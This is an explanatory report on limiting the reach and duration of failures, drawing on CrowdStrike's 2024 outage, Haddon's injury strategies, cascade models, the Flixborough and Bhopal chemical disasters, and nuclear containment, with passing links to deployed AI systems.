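# Limiting how far and how long a failure does damage, from industrial plants to deployed AI systems

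## How damage spreads after a failure, and two ways to limit it

Damage limitation is safety work done on the assumption that something will eventually fail. It includes the distances, walls, cut-offs, staged releases and fallback systems that limit how many people a failure harms and for how long. Operators of chemical plants, nuclear reactors, power grids and stock exchanges have relied on such measures for decades. Companies that run AI models for hundreds of millions of users now have to decide which of these measures to copy.

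When the Teton dam in Idaho gave way in 1976, nobody could hold back the water, but people downstream had a few hours' warning and, as the sociologist Charles Perrow notes in *Accidents, Normal*, only a few died. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for its Windows software. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, going by the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, but by then about 8.5 million computers were crashing and restarting in a loop. That was under 1% of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, yet hospitals and airlines suffered major disruption. It took until about 29 July to bring 99% of the affected software back online, based on figures in CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

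Each case began with a hazard, a source of possible harm such as the water behind the dam or the faulty update. The threatened system is whatever the hazard can harm, which may be people, equipment, software or institutions. The reach of a failure is the number of people or systems it affects. Engineers often call this the blast radius, and developers of AI agents (AI models that take actions through tools, such as running code or changing files) have borrowed the phrase. The duration of a failure is the time from its start until the damage stops. That includes the time people need to notice it, decide what to do, act and recover, which is why the CrowdStrike failure lasted days rather than 78 minutes.

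Coupling is the degree to which a failure in one part of a system quickly causes failures in others, and decoupling means reducing it. A cascade is a chain of failures in which each one triggers the next. If a storm brings down two power lines independently, that is not a cascade, because neither failure caused the other, and strengthening the connection between the lines would change nothing.

Limiting damage differs from preventing failure, which lowers the chance that something goes wrong. *Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2008) gives an example of each. An alarm that shuts off a pump before a tank overfills prevents an incident, while a sprinkler reduces the consequences of a fire that has already started. Limiting damage also differs from compensating victims, which moves the loss to somebody else without reducing it. Perrow describes a large reinsurance company that found it could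 earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by insuring carefully, so it cut back on property inspectors and took on riskier buildings. The currency gains more than covered the extra claims, but the number of fires rose.

Damage limits can work against causes that nobody has thought of, which gives them a large practical advantage over prevention. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that a shipowner can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. For software, Tian's course slides *Hazard and Risk Resolution* (2017) similarly treat damage reduction as a separate step, because some risk remains after designers have eliminated, reduced and controlled every hazard they can.

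### Changing the hazard or changing what it threatens

The physician William Haddon, who led the US highway safety agency and later an insurers' road safety institute, drew up a list of ten ways to reduce damage. The list grew out of work on injuries and started from the idea that energy injures people when it reaches the body in amounts or at rates the body cannot withstand. A rocket launch, for example, transfers an enormous amount of energy to an astronaut, but slowly enough to do no harm. Haddon published the first version in 1970 and later widened it to hazards of every kind, including oil spills, toxins and weapons. The table follows the wider version in Haddon's *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), and this report adds the right-hand column.

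| Haddon's strategy | Haddon's examples | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do not create the hazard | Not producing plutonium | Hazard (prevention) |
| 2. Create less of it | Lower vehicle speeds, less lead in paint | Hazard |
| 3. Prevent its release | Bolting mine roofs | Hazard (prevention) |
| 4. Change how fast or where it is released | Brakes, shutoff valves, reactor control rods | Hazard |
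| 5. Separate it from what needs protection, in time or space | Evacuation, isolating infectious patients | Threatened system |
| 6. Put a barrier in between | Surgeons' gloves, containment structures | Threatened system |
| 7. Change its basic qualities | Roadside poles that break away on impact | Hazard |
| 8. Make what needs protection more resistant | Immunization, earthquake-resistant buildings | Threatened system |
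| 9. Begin to counter the damage | Rescuing the shipwrecked | Threatened system |
| 10. Stabilize, repair and rehabilitate | Rebuilding after fires | Threatened system |

Engineers can limit damage in two ways. They can change the hazard by keeping less of it, making it weaker, releasing it more slowly and making sure somebody can stop it. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz's phrase "limitation of effects" belongs to this approach. They can also protect the threatened system by separating it from the hazard, shielding it, hardening it and helping it recover quickly. The two approaches overlap somewhat, because a barrier can enclose the hazard, such as a reactor, or cover what is threatened, such as a surgeon's hands.

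Hendershot uses monomethylamine, a toxic gas that plants store as a liquid, to show the effect of weakening a hazard. If it is stored at 10°C, a leak could produce a dangerous concentration as far as 1.9 km away. Chilling the tank to −6°C cuts that distance to 0.6 km for the same leak. Protecting what the hazard threatens can also limit damage. Haddon drew on the crash researcher Hugh De Haven to argue that most people who died in car crashes would have survived the same crashes in better-designed cars.

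Even when a hazard can be stopped, there must also be a way to rescue or repair what it has already harmed. Haddon's example of an industrial machine includes both an automatic shutoff and an emergency release, because a worker's hand may still be caught in the machine after it stops. Similarly, withdrawing the CrowdStrike update protected computers that had not yet received it, but it did not restart the ones that had already crashed.

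Haddon cautioned that the list helps people find options, not choose among them. It is most useful to organizations that have always relied on one or two of the ten strategies and may never have considered the rest. For that reason, Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, recommend it for almost any public health problem. They add that most of the strategies protect people without requiring them to do anything.

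### Tight coupling and the time to react

Perrow's work on coupling helps explain why the people in charge sometimes cannot stop a failure in time. In a tightly coupled system, work cannot wait, steps follow a fixed order and there is only one way to reach the goal. Supplies, equipment and staff have little slack, and the only buffers are those that designers built in. A dam, for example, is simple enough to understand, but nobody can isolate a failing part from the rest. Loosely coupled systems leave more room to recover, as when a university finds a substitute for an absent teacher or postpones a decision.

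The most dangerous systems combine tight coupling with complex interactions, in which several small failures combine in a way that designers didn't anticipate and training didn't cover. Operators then have to work out what is happening while the failure spreads, and according to Dulac and colleagues, it escalates before they understand it well enough to respond. Perrow adds that such systems are hard to organize, because tight coupling requires quick decisions at the top, where people can see the whole system, while unexpected interactions require decisions by those closest to the equipment.

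Perrow concluded that society should abandon some potentially catastrophic systems, scale them back sharply or redesign them completely. Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic. They think Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy (adding backup parts and protective devices), which makes a system more complex and can itself cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium added as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues prefer to decouple the parts of a system. Air traffic control, for instance, divides the sky into sectors with controlled handovers between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake.

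This disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because Perrow also recommends looser coupling and cites air traffic control. The main difference is that Perrow expects a redesign to sacrifice a good deal of efficiency, whereas Dulac and colleagues think simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals.

### Passive and active limits

A passive limit works just by being in place. Hendershot's example is a dike around a storage tank, which confines a spill even if no one notices or responds to it. In software, a missing permission works the same way, because a program with no access to a database cannot delete it, however badly the program malfunctions. Passive limits can still fail. A dike may crack, be full of rainwater when the tank leaks, or be too low to contain the spill if the tank suddenly collapses.

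An active limit has to detect the failure and act. It needs a sensor, some logic to decide what to do, and a device that carries out the decision, and all of them have to work on the day. Operators therefore have to keep testing an active limit for as long as the plant runs. (Haddon used the same two words in another sense, calling a measure active if the people at risk had to do something themselves. A sprinkler is passive in Haddon's sense and active in the engineers'.)

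Fire sprinklers show how well an active limit can perform. In US fires from 2015 to 2019 that were large enough to set them off, sprinklers operated 92% of the time and controlled the fire in 96% of those cases, or 88% of the fires overall, according to the National Fire Protection Association's magazine, NFPA Journal (2022). When sprinklers failed to operate, the most common reason was that someone had shut the system off before the fire. Fires stayed within the room or object where they started in 95% of cases with sprinklers present, compared with 71% without them, though some of that gap may reflect other differences between the buildings. Sprinklers were present in only 11% of structure fires between 2017 and 2021, according to Xplorlabs' *Fire Sprinkler Use and Efficiency* (2024).

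Tight coupling makes the choice between passive and active limits more important, because an active limit, unlike a wall, has to take full effect before the failure grows too large for it to contain.

### Counting harm in user-hours

A simple model puts reach and duration into one number. Total harm is the number of people affected, added up over time:

H = ∫ N(t) dt

Here N(t) is the number of users affected at time t. If that number stays constant, this is users multiplied by hours. Telecom regulators already count outages this way. The US regulator, the FCC, set its reporting threshold in user-minutes, so a 30-minute outage that potentially affects 30,000 users counts as 900,000 user-minutes.

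Suppose a fault initially affects 1,000 users, and the number affected doubles every hour until somebody stops it and everyone recovers at once. If that happens after T hours, the total damage is 1,000 × (2^T − 1) / 0.693 user-hours, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

| Response | Users affected at the end | Total user-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after five hours | 32,000 | about 44,700 |
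| Stop after four hours | 16,000 | about 21,600 |
| Stop after five hours, reach capped at 4,000 | 4,000 | about 16,300 |
| Stop after four hours, reach capped at 4,000 | 4,000 | about 12,300 |

Stopping one hour earlier more than halves the harm, because over half of it falls in the fifth hour. The cap reduces harm even further, despite the slower response. The fault reaches 4,000 users after two hours, having caused about 4,300 user-hours of harm, and each further hour adds only 4,000. A cap therefore makes a slow response much less harmful, which is useful when detection time is uncertain. A company can impose a cap by releasing an update to a small group first. CRN's *CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike introduced such staged rollouts after its outage.

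Failures can become more frequent while doing less total harm. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) counts 188 major incidents in Europe that year, up from 156 in 2023, but the user-hours lost fell from 3,906 million to 1,743 million, or from about 25 million per incident to 9 million. The report suggests better outage management as a plausible explanation. But the fall was almost entirely in losses from system failures, while losses from human error and natural events rose, so a few exceptionally large outages in 2023 might explain the fall just as well.

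By their count, cable cuts were the most frequent technical cause of incidents in 2024, at 23%, and led to 331 million lost user-hours. Faulty software changes and updates caused only 14% of incidents but led to 515 million lost user-hours. One likely reason is that a bad update can affect an operator's whole network, while a cut cable affects only the places it serves.

### Counting failures in a cascade

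Cascades need a different calculation, because each failure produces more. Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure causes directly. One initial failure leads to R more, those lead to R², and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

Arinaminpathy and McLean (2009), in *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*, use this rule for the average size of a disease outbreak. At R = 0.9 the expected total is 10, and at R = 0.5 it is 2. Lowering R helps most when R is close to 1. Going from 0.9 to 0.8 prevents five failures on average, while going from 0.5 to 0.4 prevents about a third of one. Above 1 the expected total has no limit, although a cascade may still die out by chance while it is small.

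Dobson, Carrington and colleagues measured R on a power grid in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (2017), using 10,942 automatic line outages from 14 years of a North American utility's records. They grouped outages less than an hour apart into one cascade, and split each cascade into generations wherever more than a minute passed between outages. Of the 6,687 cascades, 84% ended with the first generation. Overall, R was 0.28, which by the rule means about 1.4 outages in total for each initial one.

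That average combines cascades without bad weather, where R was 0.13, with cascades in bad weather, where it was 0.55. Some of the increase is probably not due to cascading, because a storm can knock out several lines independently within an hour. Dobson and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot fully separate these outages from cascading ones. Even so, an operator who estimates R from ordinary days will underestimate it for days with bad weather, when it matters most.

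### What the two models leave out

R also averages over parts that behave very differently. Losing a large transmission line is likely to cause more further outages than losing a small one, so *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (2015) gives each component its own rate of spread. The study also found that outages follow paths quite unlike the layout of the grid, so a barrier placed between neighbors on the map may miss the route a cascade takes. The basic rule cannot reveal these routes because, according to *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014), models of this type do not directly represent the physical mechanisms of spread. The rule also does not account for a cascade running out of components that can fail.

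The user-hours model counts every hour equally, but an hour without mobile internet is a nuisance to most people and a danger to someone trying to call an ambulance. CrowdStrike's update hit under 1% of Windows machines, but some of them were in hospitals. Harm can also grow faster than the number affected. Ambulances can go to another hospital when one loses its computers, but not when every hospital in the city loses them at once.

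Irreversible harm, such as a death or the loss of data that nobody had copied, fits the model worst because it remains after service returns. Stopping such a failure faster helps only the people it has not yet reached, so limits on reach set before the failure matter more than speed of recovery.

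## Smaller stocks and greater distances: chemical plants after Flixborough and Bhopal

The harm an accident at a chemical plant can do, and how far it spreads, depends largely on how much dangerous material the owners keep and how close to other people they keep it, which they decide years in advance. The disasters at Flixborough and Bhopal, ten years apart, showed how much these decisions matter.

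### Flixborough, 1974

The Nypro works at Flixborough, in the east of England, made an ingredient of nylon by blowing air through hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, in a row of reactors. In March 1974, staff found a crack in one reactor, removed the reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe. The pipe burst on 1 June. An estimated 30 tons of cyclohexane turned to vapor and ignited about 45 seconds later, according to the University of Michigan's *Flixborough Disaster* (2021). The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, where the windows shattered and the roof collapsed.

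The main office block at Flixborough was empty on the afternoon of the explosion, and more people would have died on a weekday, according to *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. *Flixborough*, in the French engineering reference Techniques de l'Ingénieur, says a weekday explosion could have killed as many as 500 people. The blast killed nobody outside the works but damaged 1,821 houses and 167 shops and factories, according to the official inquiry's figures in GlobalSpec's *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*.

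The plant held so much cyclohexane because the process was inefficient. As Kletz explains in *Inherently Safer Plants*, only a little of the liquid reacted on each pass, so most of it had to go round again. It was also under pressure and above its normal boiling point, so any leak would turn straight into vapor and spray. The company was storing another 330,000 gallons of cyclohexane, nearly 1,200 tonnes, without the required license, according to a question to ministers in *Flixborough Disaster*, from Hansard, the record of the UK Parliament.

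The court of inquiry blamed the temporary pipe. According to a minister's statement in Hansard (1975), it found that the original plant posed no unacceptable risk and that such a combination of errors was very unlikely to happen again. Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, agree about the pipe but add that the leak would have done much less harm if the plant had held less flammable liquid, kept it below its boiling point or put the control room further away. Any of those changes would have reduced the harm no matter which part of the plant had failed.

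### Bhopal, 1984

On the night of 2 December 1984, Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released more than 40 tons of methyl isocyanate into the poor neighborhood around it. Methyl isocyanate is a toxic liquid that evaporates easily, and its vapor stays near the ground because it is heavier than air. Many residents ran out of their homes into the cloud. Close to 3,800 people died immediately, according to the US National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012). Estimates of the number who suffered serious illness, disability or early death go as high as 200,000.

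The release began when water got into a storage tank and reacted with the contents. Refrigeration would have slowed the reaction, but the plant had moved the cooling equipment elsewhere. The scrubber meant to neutralize the vapor was not running, and the flare tower meant to burn it was out of service for maintenance. The last defense, a water curtain, was corroded and too small for the release. With these active safeguards missing or inadequate, the amount in the tank largely determined how much gas could escape.

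The plant was not making methyl isocyanate that night. The tank held a stock of it as an intermediate, a chemical made in one step and used up in a later one. Kletz describes such stocks as convenient but not essential. Ellis says in *Making Facilities Safer by Design* that similar tanks were common around the world. Companies justified the large stocks by arguing that their protective systems made a release acceptably unlikely.

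### Kletz's four strategies

Kletz, then a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, had already challenged that reasoning in a 1977 lecture, "What you don't have, can't leak". The lecture led to inherently safer design, which means avoiding or reducing a hazard before adding equipment to control it. Kletz's main strategies include intensification, substitution, attenuation and limitation of effects.

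Intensification means using so little of a hazardous material that it would hardly matter if all of it leaked. Hendershot describes a European company that used to store many tons of phosgene, a toxic gas, between the process that made it and the process that used it. The company developed a unit that starts up when phosgene is needed and feeds it directly into the next process, without storage.

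Substitution replaces a hazardous material or reaction with a safer one. Manufacturers of acrylate esters, which go into paints and plastics, once used acetylene, carbon monoxide, hydrogen chloride and nickel carbonyl, which together posed fire, poison and corrosion hazards. Most now start from propylene, which leaves fire as the main hazard.

Attenuation keeps the material but uses it in a less dangerous form. In one plant, switching from pure ammonia to a 28% solution in water cut the distance that a hazardous cloud could travel by a factor of up to ten. (An AI developer that leaves hacking material out of a model's training data is attempting something similar.)

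Limitation of effects means changing the process so that a failure does less damage, for example by limiting the energy available. In 2007, a reactor at T2 Laboratories in Florida exploded, killing four people. It normally ran at 50 pounds per square inch, but its relief disc was set to open at 400. By the time the pressure got that high, nobody could control the reaction, and the vessel blew apart with the energy of 1,400 pounds of TNT. Murphy and Ackroyd argue that a vessel that vented, or even burst, at a lower pressure would have released less energy.

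Engineers disagree about whether limitation of effects is a separate strategy. Hendershot, writing in the chemical engineering magazine CEP (2012), uses four headings (substitute, minimize, moderate and simplify) and treats any others as subsets of these. The National Research Council accordingly puts building a plant far from people under "moderate", along with dilution and refrigeration. Ellis lists separation by distance or barriers as a separate principle. *Applying the 'Limitation of Effects' ISP Strategy when Siting and Designing Facilities* (2007) mentions both conventions and argues that the measures reduce risk whatever engineers call them.

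That is mostly right, but a safety distance, unlike the dilution of ammonia, is lost if somebody builds houses within it. A plant's owner usually can't prevent that alone.

Smaller equipment is often cheaper too, yet companies have been slow to adopt it. Kletz's example is Higee, a compact rotating machine that can halve the capital cost of distillation equipment. Very few are in use, partly because distillation is a small share of a project's total cost and managers don't want to risk delaying the whole project to save a few percent.

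### How far the damage reaches

For explosions, a standard rule links the quantity of explosive to the distance at which people feel a given blast pressure:

R = Z × W^(1/3)

Here R is the distance, W is the explosive mass and Z is a constant for the chosen pressure. The cube root appears because the energy spreads through a volume. Eight times the energy can produce the same pressure throughout eight times the volume, and a sphere with eight times the volume has only twice the radius.

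| Explosive mass remaining | Distance | Area |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 79% | 63% |
| One eighth | 50% | 25% |
| One thousandth | 10% | 1% |

Halving a stock therefore shrinks the area damaged by less than half, and a large reduction in that area requires a much larger cut in the stock. At Flixborough, the blast affected every building within 600 m, an area of about 1.1 square km, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur. With an eighth of the explosive mass, the same pressure would have reached only 300 m, an area of about 0.3 square km. By the same rule, moving a building twice as far away reduces the pressure on it as much as cutting the explosive mass eightfold.

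The rule works best for compact explosives, and the blast from a vapor cloud is harder to predict. The National Archives' *Flixborough, 1 June 1974* puts the explosion at the equivalent of 16 tonnes of TNT. Burning 30 tons of cyclohexane releases roughly as much energy as 300 tonnes of TNT, so only about 5% of the energy went into the blast. That share depends on how well the vapor mixes with air and how tightly packed the surrounding equipment is, so a smaller leak in a more cramped plant could be just as destructive.

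Toxic gas can cause harm many miles from a plant. In the early 1990s Rhône-Poulenc, which had bought Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, estimated how far dangerous concentrations would spread if an underground tank there released all of its 253,600 pounds of methyl isocyanate. According to the company's estimates, reported by the National Research Council, concentrations above 5 parts per million, which may threaten life after an hour's exposure, would extend for 9 miles. Concentrations above 0.5 parts per million, which may cause serious or irreversible harm after an hour's exposure, would extend for 28 miles.

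These figures give a rough idea of what a smaller stock would achieve. If the concentration at each place is proportional to the amount released, releasing a tenth as much would bring the 0.5 boundary in from 28 miles to 9 and reduce the area inside it by a factor of nearly ten. For an explosion, the same tenfold cut would reduce the area by a factor of less than five.

### The stock at Institute

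The Bhopal plant was similar in design to the one at Institute. According to Ellis, Union Carbide decided after the disaster to reduce or eliminate storage of toxic intermediates at all similar plants. It sold the Institute plant in 1986, but the plant still had a large stock in 2008, when Bayer owned it. The maximum stock had fallen from 1 million pounds to about 200,000, according to the National Academy of Sciences study, but that was still more than twice the amount released at Bhopal. West Virginia State University, with about 3,000 students, was next door.

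The plant kept a stock of methyl isocyanate because it made the chemical almost continuously, while the pesticide units that used it ran in batches or seasonally and consumed anything from 5,000 to 100,000 pounds a day. A full store allowed each unit to stop without stopping the others. A smaller store would couple the units more tightly.

On 28 August 2008, a vessel in one of Bayer's pesticide units exploded, killing two workers. The vessel was within 80 feet of an above-ground tank for methyl isocyanate, according to ISHN's *CSB seeks comment on National Academy of Sciences study*. When filled, the tank normally held about 37,000 pounds. Debris hit the blast shield around it, a passive limit, and the tank survived. The monitors meant to detect methyl isocyanate in the air had been out of order since May. This was one reason Bayer failed to give accurate information while officials were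 advising more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors.

A year later, Bayer announced a $25 million program that would cut the maximum stock to 40,000 pounds and put all of it underground. On the same assumption as before, a complete release of that stock would still push concentrations above 0.5 parts per million out to about 11 miles, and Charleston, the state capital, is 9 miles away. The 80% cut was a large improvement but fell well short of Kletz's aim of holding so little that a complete leak hardly matters.

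DuPont came much closer to that aim. Its plant in La Porte, Texas, had used methyl isocyanate shipped from Institute. After Bhopal, restrictions on transport led the company to develop its own process in 1985. The new process made methyl isocyanate as a gas and used it almost immediately, so only a few pounds were present at any time.

The National Research Council concluded that making methyl isocyanate as a gas and using it on the spot would eliminate the risk of a catastrophic release into the community around Institute. However, the pesticide units would need a major redesign, because they used the chemical as a liquid. The gas would also be less pure, and Bayer's pesticide aldicarb needed very pure methyl isocyanate, since impurities could make the finished granules clump or give off hazardous dust. Purifying the gas first would have meant storing some of it again. A change in purity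 could also have required a lengthy new approval from the US Environmental Protection Agency.

No option was best on every count, and the Council did not pick one. It did criticize how the plant's owners had chosen their process, finding in its technical summary that neither Bayer nor the previous owners had systematically assessed inherently safer ones. Residents sued to stop the plant from restarting, and in March 2011 Bayer abandoned production of methyl isocyanate there, saying that the delays would make it miss the growing season.

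### When a smaller stock moves the risk elsewhere

The main objection to cutting stocks is that it may move the danger from the plant to the roads. A plant that installs a smaller tank may have to switch from rail deliveries to trucks, which carry about a tenth as much. Many more deliveries would then pass people who don't think of themselves as living near a chemical plant. The National Research Council adds that a leak on the road is harder to deal with, because there are no detectors and the local fire crew may know little about the chemical.

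The risk can also move to another part of the same site. With smaller stocks, units have to stop and start more often, which is when accidents are most likely. The 2008 explosion happened during a start-up. Rhône-Poulenc had earlier considered giving each of four pesticide lines its own methyl isocyanate generator, which would have reduced storage but created four times as many places for an accident to happen. The company decided that the complications outweighed the benefit of storing less.

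If a company splits one stock into four equal parts, each as likely to fail as the original, accidents become four times as frequent. If the area affected by a toxic gas is roughly proportional to the stock, each accident covers a quarter of the original area, so the average harm stays about the same. For an explosive, the cube-root rule means each accident still affects 40% of the original area, so the average harm rises by about 60%. The worst single accident is smaller in both cases, which matters if a large one would overwhelm hospitals and rescue services.

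At the Institute plant, pressure to reduce pollution helped to increase the quantity of a much more dangerous chemical, methyl isocyanate. Until 1978, the plant made the pesticide carbaryl without it. Union Carbide changed the process because the old one was corrosive, wasteful and polluting, and carbaryl then became the plant's largest use of methyl isocyanate.

To answer the objection, the Council would count the risk over the whole chain, including transport, and compare processes one hazard at a time. Whether a smaller tank helps then depends on details such as the delivery route. It also recommended that a working group develop formal methods for weighing these trade-offs, because residents, workers and owners may value them differently.

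Shrinking the tank still helps, but there is a stronger case for removing the need for storage. DuPont's process eliminated both the storage and the transport of methyl isocyanate. The best time to make such a change is before a plant is built, when the company has not yet paid for equipment or promised customers a particular product. Reducing the stock also limits the worst possible release, and that limit holds even if every alarm, valve and scrubber fails.

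### Keeping people at a distance

Land-use planning limits harm by keeping people and hazardous plants apart. IChemE's *Flixborough incident summary* lists how close the plant was to local housing among the failings there. In the Hansard debate on the inquiry, one member of Parliament counted 184 British sites with more than 100 tons of liquefied petroleum gas. He asked the government to ban new ones in urban areas and consider moving those already there. The minister replied that a committee of experts was studying siting.

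Europe's Seveso directives on major chemical accidents are named after the Italian town where a chemical release made many people ill in 1976. The first dates from 1982, and the 1996 version added land-use planning. The current version, from 2012, requires governments to consider major accidents when deciding where new plants can go, how existing plants can change and what can be built nearby. In the long term, governments must keep appropriate distances between hazardous sites and places such as homes, public buildings and recreation areas.

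The directive does not specify those distances, so each country works out its own. In Britain, which has kept similar rules since leaving the European Union, HSE draws zones around a site and gives planning authorities stricter advice for the inner zones and for buildings such as schools and hospitals. The directive covers only sites that hold at least a threshold quantity of a dangerous substance, which is 150 kg for methyl isocyanate. Companies therefore have a reason to cut their stocks, since a site below all the relevant thresholds is exempt from the directive's duties.

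Planning rules work much better on empty land than in existing neighborhoods. In 2001, an explosion killed about 30 people at a fertilizer plant that the city of Toulouse had grown to surround. France then passed a law allowing authorities to buy out or expropriate homes close to the most dangerous sites, which is far more expensive than refusing permission to build there in the first place. At Institute, the university opened in 1891, about half a century before the industrial plant next to it. A smaller stock of chemicals would have protected the students already there, whereas a limit on new buildings would not.

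## Containment and cooling at nuclear reactors: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

A chemical company can sometimes redesign a process to store almost none of a dangerous material, but the operator of a large power reactor cannot, because fuel becomes intensely radioactive as it produces energy and stays in the reactor for years. Protecting the public therefore depends on the walls around the fuel and on steady cooling. Fuel melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. These accidents released vastly different amounts of radioactive material.

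### The barriers in the three accidents

Water-cooled reactors typically have four barriers to stop radioactive material from escaping, according to *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report for the International Atomic Energy Agency. The first is the solid fuel, which traps most of the material. The second is the cladding, the sealed metal tubes that enclose the fuel. The third is the steel pressure vessel around the clad fuel, which together with its pipes holds the cooling water. The fourth is the containment, a gas-tight structure that surrounds the other three and can withstand pressure.

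At Three Mile Island, a relief valve in the cooling system stuck open while control room instruments indicated that it was closed. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the staff did not realize that they were losing water, and they cut back the emergency supply because part of the system seemed about to overfill. The core overheated, the fuel cladding failed, and radioactive material escaped through the open valve, leaving the containment as the last barrier.

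The hot cladding also reacted with steam to make hydrogen. Within ten hours the hydrogen burned inside the containment and raised the pressure by 28 pounds per square inch, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. During licensing, the company and the NRC had agreed that even after a large pipe break, hydrogen would not be significant for weeks. The containment survived, so a passive limit worked even though its designers had misjudged the hydrogen risk.

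Chernobyl's reactor had no such containment, and an explosion at the start of the accident exposed its core to the air. The Fukushima reactors had containments, but they leaked after cooling failed.

Iodine-131 is useful for comparing the accidents because it escapes easily from hot fuel and collects in the thyroid of anyone who inhales or swallows it. A petabecquerel (PBq) is 10^15 radioactive decays per second.

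| Accident | Iodine-131 released | Share of the iodine-131 in the fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Under 0.00074 PBq (20 curies) | Under 0.00004% |
| Chernobyl | About 1,760 PBq | About 60% |
| Fukushima | About 120 PBq (range 100 to 500) | About 2% (range 2 to 8%) |

The main figures for Chernobyl and Fukushima come from *Comparaison entre les principales caractéristiques des conséquences des accidents nucléaires*, a table from the French nuclear regulator, ASNR. The ranges come from *Levels and effects of radiation exposure due to the accident*, by the United Nations committee on radiation, UNSCEAR. The figure for Three Mile Island comes from the Wikipedia article *Three Mile Island accident*.

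Differences in the stock of iodine explain very little of the difference in releases. These figures imply that the fuel held about 2,400 PBq at Three Mile Island, 2,900 at Chernobyl and 6,000 in the three Fukushima reactors combined, so the largest stock was only 2.5 times the smallest.

Containment explains much, but not all, of why Fukushima did less harm than Chernobyl. UNSCEAR gives several other reasons. At Fukushima, the wind carried about 80% of the airborne release over the Pacific, whereas most of Chernobyl's fell on land. The Fukushima accident also came earlier in the growing season, most Japanese cattle were in barns, and the authorities set stricter limits on food and evacuated people more effectively. Near Chernobyl, many people drank contaminated milk because nobody had warned them.

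Averaging published estimates, UNSCEAR puts Fukushima's iodine release at about 10% of Chernobyl's, and the total thyroid dose to the population at about 3%. The smaller release therefore accounts for roughly a tenfold reduction in dose, and everything else, from the wind to the food limits, for roughly another threefold. Containment can't explain the whole tenfold reduction, because the explosion at Chernobyl also destroyed the reactor's inner barriers.

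Three Mile Island and Fukushima show how much a containment depends on cooling. Both plants had containments, yet the share of iodine that escaped was more than 60,000 times larger at Fukushima. At Three Mile Island, most of the iodine dissolved in water or stuck to metal surfaces inside the building, and operators restored steady cooling the same day. Fukushima's operators could not do so, and pressure and heat built up until the containments leaked.

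### Which levels prevent accidents and which limit them

The barriers themselves need protection, so the IAEA report describes five levels of defense in depth, each of which takes effect if the previous one fails. The last column of the table is this report's own interpretation of the levels.

| Level | Aim | Main means | Prevents or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoid failures and abnormal operation | Cautious design, high-quality construction | Prevents |
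| 2 | Detect failures and correct abnormal operation | Control and monitoring systems | Prevents |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Emergency cooling, containment systems | Mostly prevents core damage, also limits releases |
| 4 | Control severe accidents | Improvised cooling, protecting the containment | Mostly limits |
| 5 | Reduce people's exposure after a large release | Sheltering, evacuation, food controls | Limits |

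Whether a measure counts as prevention depends partly on which event is being considered. Pumping water onto a half-melted core limits damage to the core, but it may prevent radioactive material from reaching the public.

The IAEA report puts prevention first, because equipment behaves less predictably once a plant has left its normal state. It still calls for emergency plans for the surrounding area, no matter how strong the earlier levels seem. Almost three decades later, the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) concluded from experience that plants also need better mitigation and more independence between the levels.

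The targets for future plants are that severe core damage should happen less than once in 100,000 years of operation, and that a major release should be at least ten times rarer. To meet both targets, the containment and the other late defenses can fail in at most one core-damage accident in ten. That may be realistic if the causes of their failure are separate from the causes of the core damage. But a flood that disables the cooling may also disable the equipment that protects the containment, and the chance that the late defenses fail too can then be much closer to one than to one in ten.

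### The heat that remains after shutdown

Control rods can stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but, as Touran (2011) explains, the fuel continues to release decay heat, which has to be removed. This heat comes from the radioactive fragments that fission leaves behind. It makes up less than 7% of the fuel's heat while the reactor is running, according to the international standard on decay heat (ISO, 2022).

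A standard approximation gives decay heat P as a share of the power before shutdown, P0:

P/P0 = 0.0622 [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. Each fragment decays at its own rate, but the heat from a large batch falls roughly as the batch's age to the power of −1.2. At time t, the youngest fragments have age t and the oldest have age t + T. Adding up the heat over all those ages gives the difference in the brackets.

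*Calculation of Decay Heat* calls this the Wigner-Way formula and describes it as a rough approximation, since an exact answer requires tracking hundreds of substances. It is good enough for most purposes. Hokkaido University (2025) compared a formula of the same type with a simulation of about 1,300 fission products and found that the two agreed well.

For a reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 megawatts that has run for a year, T is about 31.6 million seconds. An hour after shutdown, t is 3,600 seconds, and the two terms are 0.194 and 0.032. Their difference, multiplied by 0.0622, is 0.0101, or about 1% of full power.

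| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.0% | 181 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 30 MW |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 13 MW |
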